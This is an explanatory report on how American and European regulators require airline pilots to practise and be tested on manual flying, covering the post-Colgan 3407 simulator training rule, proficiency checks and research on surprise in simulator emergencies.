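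These instructions are better than those of 2013 but have the same legal weight on line operations. FAA officials told the inspector general's auditors in 2022 that the agency does not require airlines to have a policy on automation. The auditors also surveyed 50 foreign aviation authorities, chosen at random from countries that operate Boeing aircraft. Of the 29 that replied, 22 said they did require such a policy. Pilots in those countries don't necessarily hand-fly more, because an airline can meet the requirement with a policy of using the autopilot whenever possible.

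### Quotas for hand-flying

In 2017 the FAA told airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying "unless based on scientific evidence", and gave "at least 10 hrs. /month" as an example of what not to write. In 2022 it repeated this advice but tightened the condition to "validated scientific evidence".

The FAA gave no reasons in either document, but without good data on how often pilots need to practise, an airline would have to guess at a minimum. Pilots might take a minimum that was too low as proof that they were competent, while one that was too high might lead crews to hand-fly in bad weather or heavy traffic to make up their hours at the end of the month.

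Someone would have to collect the evidence the FAA wants. To set a quota, a researcher would need to know how much pilots hand-fly, with which combinations of automation, and how well they perform afterwards. The auditors found that most airlines did not analyse how often their pilots used the autopilot. Regulators already accept minimums elsewhere, such as the number of recent landings a pilot needs to keep flying.

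The FAA is probably right that no one can yet justify ten hours or any other number. But it could have required airlines to record hand-flying without setting a minimum, and after a few years it would have had data for deciding whether a minimum made sense. It only recommended that airlines use such data.

### Europe's more cautious version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed the FAA within four months. In an April safety bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), it encouraged airlines to consider emphasising manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in line operations. EASA revised the bulletin on 23 June 2025. Both versions carry a notice on every page that the recommendations are not mandatory. In the revision, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA added that the safety concern did not warrant a Safety Directive, the stronger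 instrument available under European rules.

EASA recommended the FAA's circular as a source for airlines writing their own policies, but distanced itself from the suggestion that pilots might fly manually for extensive periods during normal operations. It thought airlines should first assess carefully under what conditions pilots may practise on commercial flights. Like the FAA, it listed factors such as weather, traffic, workload and crew experience. Its bulletin does not include the FAA's encouragement to hand-fly an entire flight.

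The case for caution is that hand-flying with passengers aboard adds risk. EASA pointed out that automation reduces workload and frees the crew to monitor, and a crew that switches it off for practice loses some of that protection. In these documents, neither agency compares the added risk on the practice flight with the reduced risk when automation fails later. EASA's approach is for each airline to watch its own flight data for deviations and adjust its policy.

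EASA relaxed its position on one point. In 2013 it recommended that airlines agree their conditions and procedures for manual flying with the national aviation authority. In 2025 it asked only that airlines describe them clearly in the operator's manual, though national authorities still have a role in putting the bulletin into practice.

In both versions, EASA described European airlines' policies in almost the same words. Some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. If that was still accurate in 2025, twelve years of recommendations had not brought airlines to a common practice. But EASA may have kept the sentence without rechecking it, since it cited no new survey of airline policies.

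### Why pilots avoid practice

A 2025 survey offers some explanations. Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, developed the work with Kathy Abbott of the FAA and presented it at an airline training conference. The trade publisher Halldale reported the results in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both figures), so they were describing what they saw among their pilots.

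One obstacle was flight-data monitoring, in which airlines record each flight and software flags those that stray outside set limits. One respondent wrote that pilots' fear of showing up in this data was "quite high" and limited their hand-flying because they did not want to look like "the bad guys". Pilots who practise on raw instrument data tend to fly less precisely than the autopilot, so they are more likely to be flagged.

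This is awkward for the FAA and EASA, which both recommend that airlines use flight data to check whether their manual-flying policies work. EASA specifically wants airlines to watch for deviations from average precision. But if pilots expect blame for each deviation, they will leave the autopilot on and the data will be falsely reassuring. Advani thought airlines' safety departments, which see the deviations, should work more closely with their training departments, which could address the causes.

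Respondents also mentioned airlines that discouraged or prohibited manual flying in line operations, as two of the nine airlines in the American audit had done. Others said less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. If that is common, the pilots with the least manual-flying skill are also gaining it most slowly.

European airlines reported the most practice. All of them said they trained manual flying in both simulators and line operations, while 17 percent of airlines worldwide used simulators alone. But 30 percent of all respondents said they had limited knowledge of how well their own pilots could hand-fly. The European respondents all claimed to know, though Advani doubted some of their answers. The percentages are weak evidence of what happens in cockpits, because there were so few airlines and managers were reporting on their own programmes. The comments about fear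 and prohibition are more useful, because managers had little reason to invent them.

Advani also described two observations from outside the survey. At one non-European airline, 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, although their landings were not necessarily bad. His team also asked a senior examiner to fly straight and level in direct law, a back-up mode in which the flight computers give the pilot much less help, and the examiner struggled. Neither observation shows how common such difficulties are, and flying in direct law is harder than flying with only the autopilot switched off.

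Most respondents favoured practice during line operations, and many wanted more of it. They were divided on whether some of it should be mandatory, and Advani warned that "Mandatory does not always lead to a better solution." A requirement could still ease pilots' fear of flight-data monitoring, because an airline that ordered them to practise could hardly blame them for flying less smoothly than the autopilot.

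## What must airline pilots practise by law?

Airlines may ignore the FAA's advice on hand-flying during passenger flights, but every American airline pilot must practise a short list of manoeuvres in a simulator, most of them by hand. The list exists because of a crash in 2009.

### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed fell too low and neither pilot noticed. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, so the nose rose, the speed fell further and the aircraft stalled. The crew also responded wrongly to the stick pusher, which pushes the nose down automatically. The aircraft hit a house, killing everyone aboard and one person on the ground.

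The NTSB gave the captain's response as the probable cause. In the explanation published with its final rule on pilot training, the FAA (2013) also stressed a contributing factor, that both pilots had failed to monitor their airspeed. Less than four months after that accident, the co-pilot flying Air France 447 also held the nose up in a stall.

At the time, American airlines had to train pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, an exercise called an approach to stall. The law did not require training in recovery from a full stall, or flight training for an upset, which is an unintended departure from the range of pitch, bank or speed found in normal flight.

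### The 2010 Act and the 2013 rule

The FAA was already revising its training rules when the aircraft crashed. A committee had sent it recommendations in 2005, and it had published a proposal on 12 January 2009, a month before the accident. The NTSB had asked for upset training as early as 1996.

Congress then passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which became law on 1 August 2010 and ordered the FAA to make a rule requiring classroom and flight training for all airline pilots in avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets. The Act also ordered remedial training for pilots who perform poorly.

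In May 2011 the FAA published a revised proposal to reorganise the training rules for pilots, flight attendants and dispatchers all at once. The agency decided that finishing the whole package would take too long, given the danger, and kept mainly the parts on rare but high-risk events. In *Pilot Training Rule*, Michael Huerta, then the FAA's administrator, called the result one of the most significant updates of airline pilot training in 20 years. The final rule appeared on 12 November 2013 and took effect on 12 March 2014, but airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply with the new flight training requirements.

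According to the FAA, the Act's training provision covers stalls and upsets and does not mention hand-flying as a separate subject. The FAA added hand-flying itself, arguing that pilots who can control the flight path without full automation are better able to prevent a stall or an upset, and to take over when the automation fails. It also repeated the concern about continuous use of autoflight from its January 2013 safety alert. Manual flying therefore became compulsory as a way of preventing one kind of accident, and only in the simulator.

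### The required manoeuvres

The requirements are in section 121.423 of Title 14, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* section on "extended envelope training". The FAA uses that term for simulator exercises that may go beyond the conditions in which engineers have checked the simulator against data from real flights. An airline must give this training to each pilot on each aircraft type. Pilots do it when they qualify on a type, then repeat it at these intervals:

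| Manoeuvre | What the pilot practises | Maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight, by hand | Controlling the aircraft just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds | 24 months |
| Loss of reliable airspeed, by hand | Recognising the fault and flying mainly by pitch and power | 24 months |
| Instrument departure and arrival, by hand | Flying the routes out of and into an airport without the autopilot steering | 24 months |
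| Upset recovery | Returning to normal flight, for example from a nose-high or nose-low position | 24 months |
| Full stall, and stick pusher if fitted | Recovering under an instructor's guidance | 24 months |
| Bounced landing | Regaining control after the aircraft bounces off the runway | 36 months |

The FAA wanted the exercise on unreliable airspeed to teach pilots how the fault appears on their own aircraft type and how it can disable other systems in turn, leaving them with varying amounts of automation. The exercise therefore includes some of the diagnosis that Casner's pilots found hard.

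The FAA's draft guidance on slow-flight training had pilots flying at speeds between the first stall warning and the stall itself. The pilots' union ALPA objected that people who practise flying through a warning learn to ignore it. The FAA agreed and moved the exercise to a speed high enough that the warning does not activate.

Before the rule, pilots already had to train on instrument departures and arrivals, but they could leave the autopilot on. Now they must fly them manually in that training. The Code of Federal Regulations does not specify whether the flight director must be off, so the section itself does not require pilots to fly a departure or arrival on raw data. It also does not require them to navigate without the map, the skill pilots failed most often in Casner's tests.

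Regulators added bounced landings to the list after accidents such as American Eagle flight 5401, which bounced on touchdown at San Juan in 2004. The captain took control and made several abrupt changes of pitch and power, and the aircraft bounced twice more before it crashed.

The FAA chose a 24-month interval for stall and upset recovery training so that airlines could combine it with the hand-flying exercises. It noted that its advisory committee had recommended upset training at least every 36 months. These reasons concern scheduling and expert judgement, not how fast pilots forget. The FAA therefore set a minimum without the evidence it expects from airlines that want a hand-flying quota on passenger flights. However, a simulator quota is easier to defend because it puts no passengers at risk.

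The compulsory practice takes little time. The FAA timed two of its own pilots in an Airbus A330 simulator in June 2012 and estimated that the new exercises would take 30 to 45 minutes of recurrent training and 90 to 135 minutes of a new pilot's initial training.

Pilots must do all this in a full flight simulator of Level C or D, the top two of four grades. These simulators move in six directions, and the FAA found the three-direction motion of the lower grades too crude for this training. An airline that cannot get enough time on one may ask to use another method. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to list the simulators and hours available, show which training it cannot fit in, and explain how its alternative would teach the same things. Permission lasts up to 12 months, and the airline can ask for an extension. The FAA expected few requests, mostly for old types such as the Convair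 580, because over 95 percent of the simulators it had evaluated for airline aircraft already met the standard.

A deviation can change only the method of stall recovery training. The FAA cannot exempt any airline from the training because Congress mandated it, according to the agency's advisory circular *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017).

### Trained but not tested

Pilots must complete the extended envelope training satisfactorily, but section 121.423 does not require a test. The FAA had proposed to test pilots on two of the exercises, full stalls and upsets, but dropped both tests after airlines, training companies and ALPA objected.

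The cargo airline Atlas Air objected to testing upsets because it thought a test would do more harm than good and would not improve pilots' responses. The FAA accepted that a successful recovery is hard to score, because so much depends on how the upset began. The reasoning against testing full stalls was different. Pilots should act at the first warning, and the recovery procedure is the same whether the aircraft is close to a stall or already in one. A full-stall test would require pilots to ignore the warnings, and might teach them to do so.

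Pilots are still tested on the approach to stall, which the FAA now calls stall prevention. The examiner sets up the conditions, and the FAA advises grading whether the pilot recognises the approaching stall promptly, applies the recovery procedure correctly and stays within the aircraft's limits. The 2013 rule also added take-offs and landings in gusty crosswinds to airline pilots' training and checks.

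The FAA also corrected its stall test. Its standards for the airline transport pilot certificate had asked for "minimal loss of altitude" during the recovery, which gave pilots a reason to keep the nose up. The FAA removed the phrase and told examiners to judge the pilot's response rather than the height lost.

After the 2009 Colgan Air crash, the NTSB recommended training pilots in full stalls that are unexpected and involve the autopilot disconnecting. The FAA encourages airlines to use surprise carefully in training but advises against it in checks. This is sensible, but it means that no examiner has to find out how a pilot copes with an unexpected stall.

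### American Airlines 587

Some airlines taught upset recovery long before the law required it, and one such programme contributed to a fatal crash. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from John F. Kennedy Airport in New York and met turbulence in another aircraft's wake. The first officer responded with large rudder pedal movements, which put more load on the tail fin than it was designed to withstand, and the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

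The NTSB concluded that the rudder movements had been unnecessary and excessive. It found that the A300's rudder system and American's own Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program had contributed. One of the programme's simulator exercises involved an excessive bank angle. According to the FAA's summary, the NTSB thought this exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does and taught him to associate it with aggressive recovery. The NTSB also thought it could have taught him control movements that would have a very different effect in a real aircraft.

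Trainers call this negative training. Colgan's crew had too little stall training, which a rule requiring more would have addressed. But a rule requiring upset practice would not have helped American, which was already doing it. The FAA responded by controlling how airlines teach. Instructors must learn the limits of the simulator they use. The recommended recovery starts early and relies on the primary flight controls. Airbus, ATR, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer wrote a common template for recovering from nose-high and nose-low upsets. The FAA also tells airlines to teach pilots to avoid rapid, full reversals of the controls, which can break the aircraft.

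### Simulators that can stall

A simulator uses measurements from test flights to calculate how an aircraft would respond to each control movement. The new rule needed measurements from full stalls, but few exist because full stalls are dangerous and test pilots spend little time in them. An aircraft also behaves very differently once it has fully stalled. The nose may drop despite the pilot's attempt to hold it up, the aircraft may roll without the pilot's input, or the airframe may shake violently.

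When the FAA published the rule, many simulators lacked the data needed to reproduce full stalls and upsets, according to FAA guidance cited in Rosenkrans (2015), *Gearing Up For 2019*. Presenters at a 2014 training conference warned airlines that a simulator flown beyond its valid range can teach misleading techniques, the danger that American 587 illustrates. Airlines were given five years to comply partly to allow for the necessary software updates, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*.

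A separate rule, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), set the technical standards for simulating full stalls, stick pushers, upsets and icing. It was published on 30 March, which left airlines three years to prepare. The FAA accepted engineering predictions, combined with expert judgement, for the parts of a stall that test flights had not covered. It also wanted the instructor's screen to show when the simulator had left its valid range.

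Better software cannot make a simulator on the ground reproduce the sustained forces that press a pilot into the seat during a recovery. Calspan and ETC, two training companies with an interest in the outcome, told the FAA that simulators also fail to reproduce the stress of a real loss of control. They suggested adding specially modified aircraft or machines that generate continuous g-forces. The FAA replied that it did not have enough information to judge whether such methods were safe and effective.

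### Eleven accidents in 22 years

To justify the rule, the FAA reviewed accidents from 1988 to 2009 in which the NTSB had identified causes that the new training addresses. It found 11 that the rule might have prevented or made less severe, in which 601 people died. World Airline News reported the FAA's estimates that from 2019 to 2028 the rule would cost the industry between $274.1 million and $353.7 million and bring $689.2 million in benefits, roughly two to two and a half times the cost.

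The estimated benefit depends on how much the training would have helped in each of the 11 accidents, and that varies. The FAA thought it would likely have mitigated the Colgan crash, which is easy to believe. The case is weaker for USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. Its rudder swung to its limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the pilots' command, because a hydraulic part had failed. The FAA claimed only that upset training "may have prevented or mitigated" the crash. USAir 427 and American 587 account for 397 of the 601 deaths, so the estimate is sensitive to assumptions about those two crashes.

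Several airlines objected to the calculation and wanted the FAA to count only the most recent ten years, because accident rates had fallen so much. When the FAA did this, the estimated benefits rose by about 17 percent. That increase is weaker support for the FAA's calculation than it seems, because a ten-year period ending in 2009 still includes American 587, the deadliest accident on the list. Southwest, commenting on an earlier, broader proposal, argued that at most four of the accidents behind it involved pilots' actions in flight, and that the NTSB had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of them. The FAA replied that it had redone the analysis for the narrower final rule.

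The costs look firmer, and consist mostly of pilots' time and simulator hire at $500 an hour. The FAA assumed that airlines could fit the exercises into existing training days, but the benefits still exceeded the costs when it added an extra day of travel. Among 22 small airlines with usable figures, it expected two to spend more than one percent of their annual revenue on compliance. It refused to exempt small airlines because they had been involved in some of the past accidents.

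Even if only half the benefit the FAA estimated were due to the rule, that half would nearly cover the highest cost estimate. The case for the rule holds even under quite sceptical assumptions, mainly because the training is cheap and one airliner crash is so expensive.

### Europe and ICAO

American, European and international regulators developed their approach to upset training together. EASA and the FAA took part in seven meetings that ICAO hosted in 2012 to agree on methods, and the FAA adopted the term "stall prevention" as a result. ICAO published its manual on upset training in March 2014.

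Training under the manual starts earlier in a pilot's career than under the FAA's rule. As Rosenkrans describes it, pilots first experience upsets in a real aeroplane, while they are working towards a commercial or multi-crew licence. Simulators then let them practise as a crew, with the instruments and procedures of a particular airliner. The FAA's rule applies once a pilot joins an airline, and it keeps the exercises on the ground because the agency considered them too dangerous to fly. The two approaches can complement each other because a real aeroplane supplies the physical forces that a simulator lacks.

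After Air France 447, the BEA's recommendation to EASA included stall practice at high altitude. In the United States, the FAA recommends such exercises but does not require them, and each airline chooses its scenarios for the approach to stall.

### Judging the rule by accident figures

Even a clear fall in loss-of-control accidents after the March 2019 compliance date would be weak evidence that the rule works, because these accidents are so rare among American airlines. The FAA described three stall or upset accidents among its 11: USAir 427, American 587 and Colgan 3407. Three in 22 years is about one in the seven and a half years since the compliance date. If such accidents happen at random at that rate, there would be a better than one-in-three chance of none over that period, even if the training had done nothing.

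The starting date is also unclear, because airlines could adopt the training at any time during the five years before it became compulsory. The Regional Airline Association's *RAA Acknowledges Pilot Training Rule Announcement* (2013) claimed that many airlines were already doing what the rule required. The association had an interest in saying so, but the FAA had similar evidence. In 2009, two airline associations reported that all their members had already followed the FAA's advice on bounced landings. If many airlines improved their training early, part of the benefit would have appeared before 2019.

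Other rules from the same years, as listed by AOPA, the American association for private pilots and aircraft owners, were a December 2011 rule on pilot fatigue and a July 2013 rule that raised the qualifications for first officers. The July 2013 rule requires first officers to hold the same airline transport pilot certificate as captains. The FAA took account of these other rules when it estimated how likely the new training would have been to prevent each accident.

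Aircraft have changed as well. The FAA notes that types with built-in stall protection have generally had fewer stall accidents, so stalls would become rarer as airlines replaced older aircraft, regardless of what pilots practised.

Stall warnings are a better measure of the training's effect than stalls because they are much more common. Airlines already record flight data, and they adopted the training at different times between 2014 and 2019. A researcher could compare how often stall warnings went off, and how quickly crews responded, at airlines that started early and airlines that started later. That would separate the effect of the training from industry-wide changes, although the early adopters may have been safer to begin with. Section 121.423 does not require airlines to report the data such a study would need.

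## How are pilots tested, and does a pass in the simulator carry over to a real emergency?

The main test is the proficiency check. Pilots generally know which manoeuvres it will include, which makes the test fair but limits how much can be learned from a pass. American airlines must also teach stall and upset exercises, but pilots do not have to pass an examiner's test on them.

### The standard schedule

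The schedule is in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is stricter for captains than for first officers:

| Requirement | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | May take simulator courses instead |
| Further simulator sessions | A check or a simulator course every 6 months | A check or a simulator course every 12 months, and a check or a line-oriented course every 24 |
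| Line check on an ordinary flight | Every 12 months | Not required |
| Recent flying | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |

A simulator course is training given by an instructor. Under the eCFR's *Training Program* rules, each pilot spends at least four hours at the controls and practises either the manoeuvres from the proficiency check or a simulated trip. In the simulated trip, called line-oriented flight training, a complete crew flies two flight segments and deals with faults and emergencies that could happen in service.

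As the rules are worded, a first officer who has qualified on an aircraft type could, unlike a captain, keep taking these courses and never face another proficiency check on it. The first officer would still have to complete each course satisfactorily, but no examiner would need to be present.

In a line check, a captain flies at least one ordinary flight over a typical part of the airline's routes while an examiner observes. The rule does not require hand-flying, so a captain can pass with the autopilot on for most of the flight.

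### Three landings in 90 days

The recent-experience rule, in the eCFR's *Pilot qualification* section, bars pilots from working on an aircraft type unless they have made three take-offs and three landings on it in the past 90 days. Pilots may do these in a simulator one grade below the one the FAA requires for stall training.

Pilots who miss the deadline must make three take-offs and landings under an examiner's supervision. One take-off must include the failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an ILS approach to the lowest limit the airline is authorised to use. The examiner can ask for extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

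This rule is the closest thing American airlines have to a compulsory hand-flying quota on ordinary flights, but it counts landings regardless of how the pilot flew them. It also sets a low minimum. The long-haul first officers tested by Haslbeck and Hoermann landed more than twice as often as the rule requires, yet flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

Pilots new to an aircraft type must also fly at least 100 hours on ordinary flights within 120 days of passing their check or qualifying test, to consolidate what they have learned. An airline can extend the period to 150 days if the pilot takes refresher training or satisfies an examiner on a supervised flight.

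### What is in the check

The proficiency check starts with an oral or written examination on the aircraft's systems and procedures. The flying part, set out in Appendix F to the airline rules, includes:

- take-offs in normal conditions, in a crosswind and on instruments, one take-off that the pilot abandons on the runway, and one in which an engine fails after the speed at which the pilot is committed to continuing
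- a departure route, an arrival route and a holding pattern
- ILS approaches, including one flown by hand with an engine out, and two types of approach that have no precise vertical guidance
- missed approaches, and a landing that the pilot abandons about 50 feet above the runway
- recovery at the first sign of a stall, with the aircraft set up for take-off, for cruise and for landing
- a landing with reduced engine power
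- as many emergencies, such as fire, smoke or loss of cabin pressure, as the examiner needs to see

Examiners may waive some items for pilots already qualified on the aircraft, including two of the three stall recoveries and the holding pattern, which gave pilots trouble in the studies by Gillen and by Lubold and colleagues. Training must cover loss of reliable airspeed, which began the Air France 447 accident, but it isn't a set item in the check.

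Appendix F gives no limits in feet or knots for most of the check. Pilots must show proper control of speed, altitude and direction, in line with the aircraft manual and the airline's procedures. They must also show good judgement, including in situations no procedure covers. Examiners therefore have a lot of discretion. For example, they can simulate an engine failure at any point in the check, which lets them add some surprise.

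Appendix F uses the words "manually controlled" for only one exercise, the ILS approach with an engine out. In its 2022 circular, the FAA also counts the take-off with an engine failure as hand-flown. For much of the rest of the check, pilots can engage the autopilot as soon as the aircraft reaches the minimum height for using it. This is sensible in a real emergency because it leaves pilots more attention for diagnosing the fault, but in a check it also gives the examiner less time to see how well they fly by hand. Appendix F does not require examiners to record how long a pilot flies by hand, so two pilots with the same pass may have hand-flown very different amounts.

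### Who the examiners are

Most examiners are check pilots. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes them as agency-approved airmen with the right knowledge, training, experience and demonstrated ability. An FAA inspector can also give the check.

The airline must provide enough check pilots for its crews, and it can also hire a training centre that holds an FAA certificate. Check pilots must hold a captain's licences and pass a captain's checks on the aircraft type. They learn to grade performance and spot insufficient training. At least every 24 months, an FAA inspector or a designated examiner employed by the airline must watch each of them conduct a check or supervise a new pilot on the line.

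An airline employee may test a colleague while another employee of the same airline checks the examiner. That is a conflict of interest, particularly when the airline is short of pilots. The arrangement also has advantages. Check pilots know the aircraft and the airline's procedures well, and the FAA does not need to keep its own examiners current on every type. The airline also has a strong interest in not letting an incompetent pilot fly. As safeguards, the FAA approves each check pilot and may give or observe checks itself. How well these safeguards work depends on how often inspectors attend, and the rules allow a check pilot to go for years without seeing one.

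### What happens after a failure

A pilot who fails a manoeuvre does not necessarily fail the check. The examiner can stop to give extra training, then have the pilot repeat that manoeuvre and any others that seem necessary. A pilot who still can't perform satisfactorily is not allowed to serve on airline flights until he or she has passed a proficiency check.

Coaching during the check is a humane way to treat a pilot who made one mistake, and it ensures that the pilot leaves with the skill refreshed. But the examiner then certifies only that the pilot could fly the manoeuvre by the end of the session, perhaps at the second attempt. A pilot whose engine fails on a real take-off gets only one attempt.

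Under the eCFR, airlines' training programmes must also regularly analyse each pilot's performance, identify pilots with deficiencies or multiple failed checks, give them remedial training and track them. This implements the remedial training requirement in the 2010 Act that followed the Colgan crash. Airlines decide how many failures trigger the process and what the extra training contains, because the FAA does not specify either.

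Failures can also affect the airline. Pilots who progress well may skip some scheduled flight training hours and go straight to their check. If pilots fail 20 percent of these early checks at one training base over six months, the airline loses this option there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

### The Advanced Qualification Program

Airlines can choose to replace the standard schedule with a programme of their own, as the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) explains. The idea came from a task force of government and industry representatives that met in 1987. The FAA introduced this option through a special regulation in October 1990 and moved it into the permanent airline rules in 2005.

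The airline analyses the pilot's job task by task, sets standards of proficiency from that analysis, and builds its training and tests around them, with no fixed number of training hours. It may change what, when and how it tests if the FAA approves and the data show that the result is at least as safe as the standard rules.

According to the FAA, the main objection to the traditional check is that it breaks a flight into separate exercises. Most accidents develop through a chain of errors that nobody catches, and testing manoeuvres separately resets the situation before such a chain can form. In the line operational evaluation used under the Advanced Qualification Program, a crew flies a whole scenario, and evaluators grade its technical skill together with its communication, judgement and division of work.

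Airlines can add a "first look", in which pilots fly selected manoeuvres before practising anything in that session. This comes closer than a normal check to measuring skill fade, because the pilots have had no chance to refresh the skill. The programme requires each airline to collect performance data good enough for both the airline and the FAA to judge whether the training works.

Captains may be tested less often than under the standard schedule, which requires a simulator session every six months. A cycle initially lasts up to 24 months and must include at least two evaluation periods, so a captain could have one formal evaluation a year. The FAA may later allow a cycle of up to 36 months if the airline can justify it.

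Airlines in the programme can also use no-notice line checks, which the pilot learns about only when the examiner arrives. Each captain must have at least one every 24 months, and each year the airline must give at least half as many checks as it has captains. Captains cannot prepare for a no-notice check, but the examiner cannot fail an engine or block the airspeed probes on a passenger flight, so the check tests how a captain behaves on an ordinary day.

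### Evidence-based training

Evidence-based training is the newer alternative, used mainly by airlines outside the United States. ICAO set out the method in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013). The method's designers argued that the traditional list of manoeuvres came largely from accidents to early jets, and that repeating the same worst cases did not prepare pilots for the situations modern crews face. They chose new topics using accident reports, training records and data from ordinary flights.

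A session begins with an evaluation, in which the crew flies a realistic scenario. The instructor uses this to decide what each pilot needs, and spends the rest of the session on manoeuvres and further scenarios. Pilots receive grades for general competencies, including controlling the flight path by hand, controlling it through the automation, solving problems and managing workload. An EU regulation of December 2020 allows airlines with an approved programme to use these sessions in place of the regular proficiency checks.

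An airline in the Advanced Qualification Program tests whether crews meet standards it derived from its own operation, while instructors in evidence-based training look for abilities that should help in any emergency, including one nobody has anticipated. If those abilities are general, evidence-based training should carry over better to real emergencies. But instructors will find it harder to agree on a grade for problem-solving than on whether a pilot strayed 300 feet from the required altitude, so a problem-solving grade is a poor basis for ending a pilot's career.

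### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Emergencies such as stalls and engine failures on take-off are too rare for anyone to compare pilots' check results with how they later performed in the air. Researchers have instead given pilots the same simulator emergency with and without warning.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training and testing: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each one both as they had practised it and in a less predictable form, as it might occur on a real flight. They responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

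The researchers thought that pilots had learned the response by rote and had little practice in recognising the event and choosing what to do. That fits how checks work, because a pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't have to diagnose the failure. The explanation also fits Air France 447, whose crew had rehearsed the airspeed fault in the simulator.

A second experiment had a similar result. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, both when they expected it and when they didn't. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

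Both studies were small, and the pilots were in a simulator, where they knew that nobody could get hurt. Real danger might make the gap larger. Pilots in a simulator also expect researchers or instructors to cause trouble, so the surprise was probably milder than in the air. Both differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem.

The same researchers then tested a remedy. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling control problems in an aircraft model that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable, unvarying way, and the other ten practised the same failures in an unpredictable, varied way. Both groups then flew a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they had learned.

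The group with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but understood the problem better and performed better in the surprise test. The groups did not differ significantly on two control tests, which the researchers included to check whether one group had simply become used to surprises or to the controls.

The predictable group was faster during practice but did worse in the later test, so an examiner who sees a pilot perform a rehearsed exercise smoothly can be misled about how that pilot will cope with an unrehearsed one. The experiment had only ten pilots per group and tested them soon after practice, so it doesn't establish how long the other group's advantage lasts or how large it would be on an aircraft the pilots fly every week.

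### The FAA's doubts about familiar exercises

The FAA has accepted much of this criticism in its advice to airlines. In a 2022 circular, it warns that familiar hand-flown exercises may not measure real skill. Its example is the approach with an engine out, the one exercise that its own Appendix F explicitly requires pilots to fly manually.

The FAA suggests mixing expected and unexpected scenarios. For example, a pilot might fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. The agency criticises checks that begin much later, with the aircraft already lined up and set for landing. It says these test basic hand control but very little of the planning, communication and management of speed and height that come before.

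The FAA also advises airlines not to stop an exercise too soon. If the system that balances the aircraft's pitch starts running uncontrolled, for example, a pilot can complete the first memorised steps in moments. The harder part is diagnosing the fault, working through checklists and landing an aircraft that no longer handles normally, so the FAA wants the test to continue to the landing. It noted that accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations, and that these errors are related to weak cognitive skills. This is consistent with the trouble Casner's pilots had at Memphis.

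Airlines are not required to follow any of this, and it is in tension with the FAA's 2017 advice on stalls, which discouraged surprise in checks. Caution is reasonable because an unfair test is hard to defend when a pilot's job depends on the result. It is difficult to make a surprise equally hard for everyone, and pilots will tell each other about it, so the first pilots tested face a harder exam than the last.

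A reasonable compromise would keep the known manoeuvres as the minimum that every pilot must pass, and put most of the surprises into training and first-look exercises, where a poor result leads to more practice. Failing a rehearsed manoeuvre is strong evidence that a pilot should not be flying, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the pilot would cope with a real emergency, because pilots usually do not have to recognise the emergency during the check.

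### What makes the regime possible

Despite these weaknesses, the FAA can require every airline captain in the United States to demonstrate certain skills and can ground those who fail. It can do so because seven elements are in place:

| Element | How American airline rules provide it |
|---|---|
| A defined task | Appendix F lists the manoeuvres |
| A named licence-holder | Each pilot qualifies individually, on a particular aircraft type, and the result goes into that pilot's record |
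| A realistic simulator | The FAA approves each simulator for the aircraft type and the particular manoeuvre |
| A pass standard | The pilot must fly within the aircraft's limits and the airline's procedures, to the examiner's satisfaction |
| An authorised examiner | The FAA approves check pilots by name, and someone observes them every 24 months |
| An interval | Every 12 months for captains, with a further simulator session every six |
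| The power to remove someone from duty | The airline may not use a pilot who has failed, and the pilot may not serve |

Hand-flying on passenger flights has no pass standard or set interval, and full-stall and upset training has no test. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2016 that pilots' proficiency evaluations did not specifically assess monitoring.

Any regulator can choose an interval between tests, even without good evidence for it, but a realistic simulator takes years of work and data from real aircraft. The FAA also requires a daily check of each simulator and a log of its faults. Defining the task lets different examiners apply the same test, but it also lets pilots rehearse.

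A regulator can fairly remove someone from duty only if it knows whom it is testing and trusts both the examiner and the standard. Under the American rule, an airline that rosters a pilot after a failed check breaks the law, and so does a pilot who accepts the flight.

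## Which other jobs require people to prove they can work when automation fails?

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States follow rules much like those for pilots. Each operator holds a personal licence, takes a practical test every year and must keep working shifts to stay current. Electricity grid operators and ships' navigation officers also need personal certificates, but once they qualify, they face much weaker tests of how they would cope without their usual equipment.

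### Reactor operators

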